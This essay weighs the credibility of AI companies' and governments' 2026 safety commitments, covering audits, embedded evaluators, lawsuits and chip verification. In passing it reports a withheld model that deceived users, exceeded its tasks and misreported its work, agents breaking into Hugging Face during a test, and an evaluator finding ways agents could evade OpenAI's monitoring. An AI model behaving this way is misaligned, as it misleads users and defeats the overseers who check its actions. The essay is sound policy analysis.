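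The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains a narrower promise than the old one. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This promise is easier to believe because it applies when Anthropic has the least to lose by waiting. For the same reason, it will prevent fewer dangerous decisions. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the condition holds, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

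OpenAI has a similar escape clause, which says it may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Such a clause keeps a sincere company from being the only one to hold back, but a reluctant company can use it as an excuse to relax its requirements. Outsiders could more easily tell which kind of company they were dealing with if someone other than the company judged what the rival had done.

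### Three questions to ask about a statement

A reader can apply the same reasoning to a statement that isn't a promise by asking what the speaker gains if people believe it, what the speaker loses if it is false, and who can check it. A large gain is a reason for suspicion only if the speaker would also get it from a false statement. The loss matters only if a liar would suffer it, which requires someone who can discover the lie and is willing to report it.

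| Statement from 2026 | Gain if believed | Loss if false | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six companies will hire outside auditors | Less pressure for binding rules | Embarrassment, perhaps a stricter law | Anyone can confirm the hiring, but few can judge the audit |
| OpenAI held back a model because it was unsafe | A reputation for caution | Staff or evaluators might contradict it | The public can see that the model isn't on sale, but not the test results |
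| Evaluators inside the companies can report freely | Some of the evaluators' credibility | An evaluator might protest or leave | Mainly the evaluators |
| A former employee thinks the companies are irresponsible | Attention and influence | The respect of colleagues | Current staff and evaluators, in part |
| Executives think AI could cause a catastrophe | Influence over new rules, and an impression of powerful products | Very little if they give no date | Nobody yet |

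The answers rarely settle whether a statement is true, but they help a reader work out what further evidence to ask for in each case.

### The Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for each company to set up four layers of checks, including outside evaluation and supervision by independent board members. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

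The original text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

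Supporters can point out that even a vague pledge can be checked if it has dates. On 1 January, reporters can ask each company who its auditor is, and any company without one will have broken a public promise to the president. The Accord also mentions possible future "laws or regulations", so failure might lead to stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

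A sceptic would reply that the pledges are voluntary, that the companies set their own standards, and that the auditors have no deadline. There is also a precedent in the voluntary commitments that seven companies gave the Biden administration in 2023. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that these called for some third-party oversight but didn't say who would do the auditing.

Hiring an auditor is weak evidence that a company takes safety seriously, because nearly every company will do it. Suppose 98 percent of companies that take safety seriously would hire one by the deadline, and so would 90 percent of those that only want to look serious. Hiring an auditor would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.09. If 60 percent of the serious companies would let the auditor publish criticism of them, and only 10 percent of the others would, allowing publication would have a ratio of six.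 Anyone judging the Accord should therefore look at the auditors' contracts, especially what the auditors may see and publish, and whether the company can dismiss them for an unwelcome finding.

### A model that OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked it to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, on staying within its authorised task and on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

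OpenAI gave up sales that a careless company would probably have taken, which is better evidence than a promise. Jain's explanation was also specific and unflattering. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have blamed a technical delay.

It is less clear how much OpenAI gave up by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so its customers already had something new. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers also don't want an assistant that misreports its work, so a company that cared only about revenue might have made the same decision. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal reported it.

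A stronger test would be whether OpenAI held back a model that customers loved but that was dangerous mainly to other people, while a rival sold a similar one. Commercial caution would no longer explain that decision.

OpenAI reported another costly step that is harder for outsiders to check. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company then paused certain frontier training for two weeks to improve its security and monitoring, and held back some larger training runs for longer. Anyone can see that a model hasn't been released, but only someone with access to OpenAI's computers can confirm that the company wasn't training one.

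### Inspectors who work inside the companies

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

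Some redaction is reasonable, because a report could otherwise reveal trade secrets or show attackers a weakness. But a company could also use redaction to hide bad news. Suppose 30 percent of companies have a serious problem, and inspectors find it 80 percent of the time. If the inspectors publish freely, a company with a clean report still has an 8 percent chance of having the problem. If the company can secretly remove half of the bad findings, that chance rises to 20 percent.

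Showing where the cuts are solves much of this, because readers can then be as suspicious of a gap as Milgrom's buyer is of a salesman's silence. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public versions of its risk reports. Outside reviewers of these reports, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, may say publicly whether they agree with the redactions and whether the missing material matters to their disagreements with the company. But the policy requires an outside review only if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee Anthropic, asks for one. Anthropic's leaders, board or trustees decide whether the redactions are significant, and a review that the trust requests may stay private.

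METR's record is further evidence that its access allows real scrutiny. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, it reported several ways an AI agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring. It also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a major stage of training, when the tests began. An evaluator that had given up its independence would probably not have published these findings.

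Evaluators still depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that one of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, but they can ask whether METR's agreement protects staff who answer its questions. They should also ask who pays the evaluator and whether the evaluator would survive if the company ended the arrangement.

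### A resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged afterwards, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*.

Coxon's resignation was a costly signal, since few people give up a job at a leading AI company to make a point they don't believe. How costly it was depends on the pay and shares Coxon gave up and on what other work was available. Someone with Coxon's access may also have seen things that outsiders haven't.

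But sincerity doesn't make a person right, and resignations are an unrepresentative sample of employees' views. In a company of 5,000 people, if one in a thousand would resign in protest however careful the company was, the public will hear five warnings. The thousands who stay attract no attention, and some stay partly because the company pays them well. The same newsletter reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged current models to be low-risk. So Coxon and a senior colleague who stayed both took the danger seriously, and their disagreement may have been about what to do.

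The most useful parts of a resignation letter are the claims that others can confirm. An evaluator could check "the company skipped this test before that launch", but not "the company is reckless", which is an opinion. Several people leaving independently over the same specific event would be much stronger evidence than one person leaving over general worries.

Former employees' silence is informative only if they are free to speak. Anthropic promises in its policy not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. If a company makes no such promise, readers should ask what departing staff have signed before treating their silence as approval.

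### Warnings from the people selling the product

Executives' warnings about AI risk are hard to interpret because they can both help and hurt the company. Warning that a product might threaten humanity makes it sound powerful, and can encourage rules that large companies can afford to follow and small rivals can't. But it may also frighten customers and invite restrictions on the company's own business. A statement against the speaker's interest is strong evidence, but readers can't be sure whether these warnings are against the company's interest.

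Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have reason to list even remote risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later complain that nobody told them. The warning would probably be there whether Anthropic thought the chance was 20 percent or one in a million, though someone inclined to trust the company may see it as telling investors something they would rather not hear. A prospectus that called the risk negligible would be more informative, because investors could sue over that claim if it proved wrong.

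Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went beyond expressing concern and said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay could be expensive, and it would spare OpenAI some pressure from shareholders to release models early. But the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so it may not have given up much money.

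When an executive warns that "AI could be catastrophic," a reader can ask how likely the executive thinks that is, what evidence would change that estimate, and what the company will do if the danger grows. The warning alone is compatible with almost any belief and any policy. An executive who says "We will stop this training run if the model evades our monitoring in more than one test in a thousand, and METR will publish the result" stands to lose credibility if the company breaks that promise.

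### How lawsuits change the price of talk

Two lawsuits have increased the legal risk of making some of these statements. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued the same companies and Meta to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits cite the leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*.

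The plaintiffs in one suit object to slowing down and those in the other object to carrying on, so an executive who reads both may conclude that saying nothing is safest.

Legal risk makes a warning more credible if it falls mainly on people who don't mean what they say, but the legal risk of warning about AI may fall mainly on those who do. Suppose a public warning would add 100 to a company's damages if its AI later caused harm, because it would prove that the company knew of the danger. An executive who thinks the chance of harm is 30 percent expects the warning to cost 30. One who thinks the chance is 1 percent, and issues warnings for publicity, expects it to cost 1. If being heard is worth 20 to each of them, the sincere executive keeps quiet and the one seeking publicity issues the warning. This reverses Spence's condition that a signal should cost less for the better type, here the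 sincere executive.

The law can also punish silence, as when a company hides a known defect from its customers. If the expected penalty for concealment exceeds the cost of warning, the sincere executive will speak after all. The suits' effect on honesty therefore depends on how courts treat companies that said nothing, which neither suit has settled.

The subscribers' suit raises a separate difficulty, which is that a statement meant to help AI companies coordinate on safety could look like an offer to collude. In Charness's experiment, a simple statement of intent let people coordinate on the outcome they both preferred. The equivalent for AI companies is "We will pause if our competitors do." Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious of such statements, because companies that agree to slow down may also be protecting their profits from a better product. Amodei had asked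 the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption in *AI & Antitrust*, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

A regulator could reduce both problems by requiring every company to answer the same questions separately. No company would then need to speak first or address its rivals, and a refusal would stand out. The legislature could bar courts from treating an honest answer as an admission of fault, while keeping the penalties for false answers. Until something like this exists, readers shouldn't assume that an executive who has stopped warning about AI is no longer worried about it.

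### Signals between governments

Governments face the same difficulty with more at stake, since a state that wrongly believes its rival is racing may speed up its own military projects. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describe four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the sender bears the cost. The table lists Fearon's two kinds first, and its last column matches each of the four to an event from 2026.

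| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from *Decoding Intentions* | Nearest case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models | The White House Accord |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | OpenAI's cancelled launch |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Accounting for the chips in data centres | Evaluators who stay inside a company |
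| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to earn some of it back | Research into models that people can understand better | OpenAI's training pause, which it used to improve security |

Installment costs, which a government bears repeatedly over time, suit a promise to hold back because the promise has to last. A government that spends heavily on a testing centre this year may still start a secret project next year. If it lets inspectors in every month, it bears a new burden each time, and stopping would warn everyone else.

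A government usually has to give up more to reassure a rival than to threaten one. An honest government loses little by making a threat that works, because it never has to carry it out. But if it promises restraint, it must forgo whatever it could have built, even when everyone believes the promise. Governments may therefore send too few reassuring signals even when they would like to be believed.

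Statements about AI are harder to judge because private companies do most of the work, and their interests may differ from their government's. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner point out that commitments are more credible when officials and companies give compatible messages. On the day of the Accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" AI, while the head of one signatory was the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. A foreign government could quote either man to support what it already believed. It would learn more from changes in budgets, chip orders and inspection rights.

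Signals can also reach people they weren't meant for. *Decoding Intentions* gives the example of American statements about "democratic AI", which show commitment to certain values but may alienate partners who don't share them. It recommends that officials use tabletop exercises and talks with both allies and competitors to learn, before a crisis, how each side interprets the other's signals.

### What inspectors can count

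Inspection can remove the need to take some promises on trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check that others are following rules on large AI projects. One relies on security features built into AI chips, and two on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. When the paper was published, much of this technology didn't exist, and nobody had tested the rest against someone determined to cheat.

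Several imperfect checks can add up to a good one. If each of the six checks caught 40 percent of violations and their failures were independent, together they would catch about 95 percent. The combined rate would be lower if the checks tended to fail together. For example, a government that can bribe the inspectors may also be able to frighten the whistleblowers.

Inspectors can also check AI chips with the sampling method used to check a report's references. Suppose a country registers 100,000 AI chips and secretly uses 2 percent of them for a banned project. If inspectors could tell what any one chip had been doing, 150 random checks would find at least one diverted chip 95 percent of the time. Sampling the register would miss unregistered chips, so inspectors would also need records from chip makers and a way to spot hidden data centres, perhaps from their electricity use.

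Early detection changes the payoffs in Aumann's game. In the original, a laboratory that pauses alone gets 0, perhaps because it discovers too late that its rival has pulled ahead. If inspectors would expose the rival within weeks, the laboratory could resume work after losing only a little ground. If it then got 6 instead of 0, it should pause when it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to pause, instead of 87.5 percent. Inspection can have this effect without being perfect or leading to punishment, as long as the laboratory learns what its rival is doing in time to respond.

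Inspection has its own risks. Inspectors may learn commercial or military secrets, and a government could use the same monitoring devices to control companies or critics at home. Better methods may also let developers build a dangerous model with fewer chips, so a chip limit that was safe one year could be too loose the next.

Two governments could sign a promise to develop AI "responsibly" and then accuse each other of breaking it, with no way to settle the dispute, because an inspector can't measure good intentions. If they instead agree on a maximum number of chips for any single training run, an inspector can count the chips.
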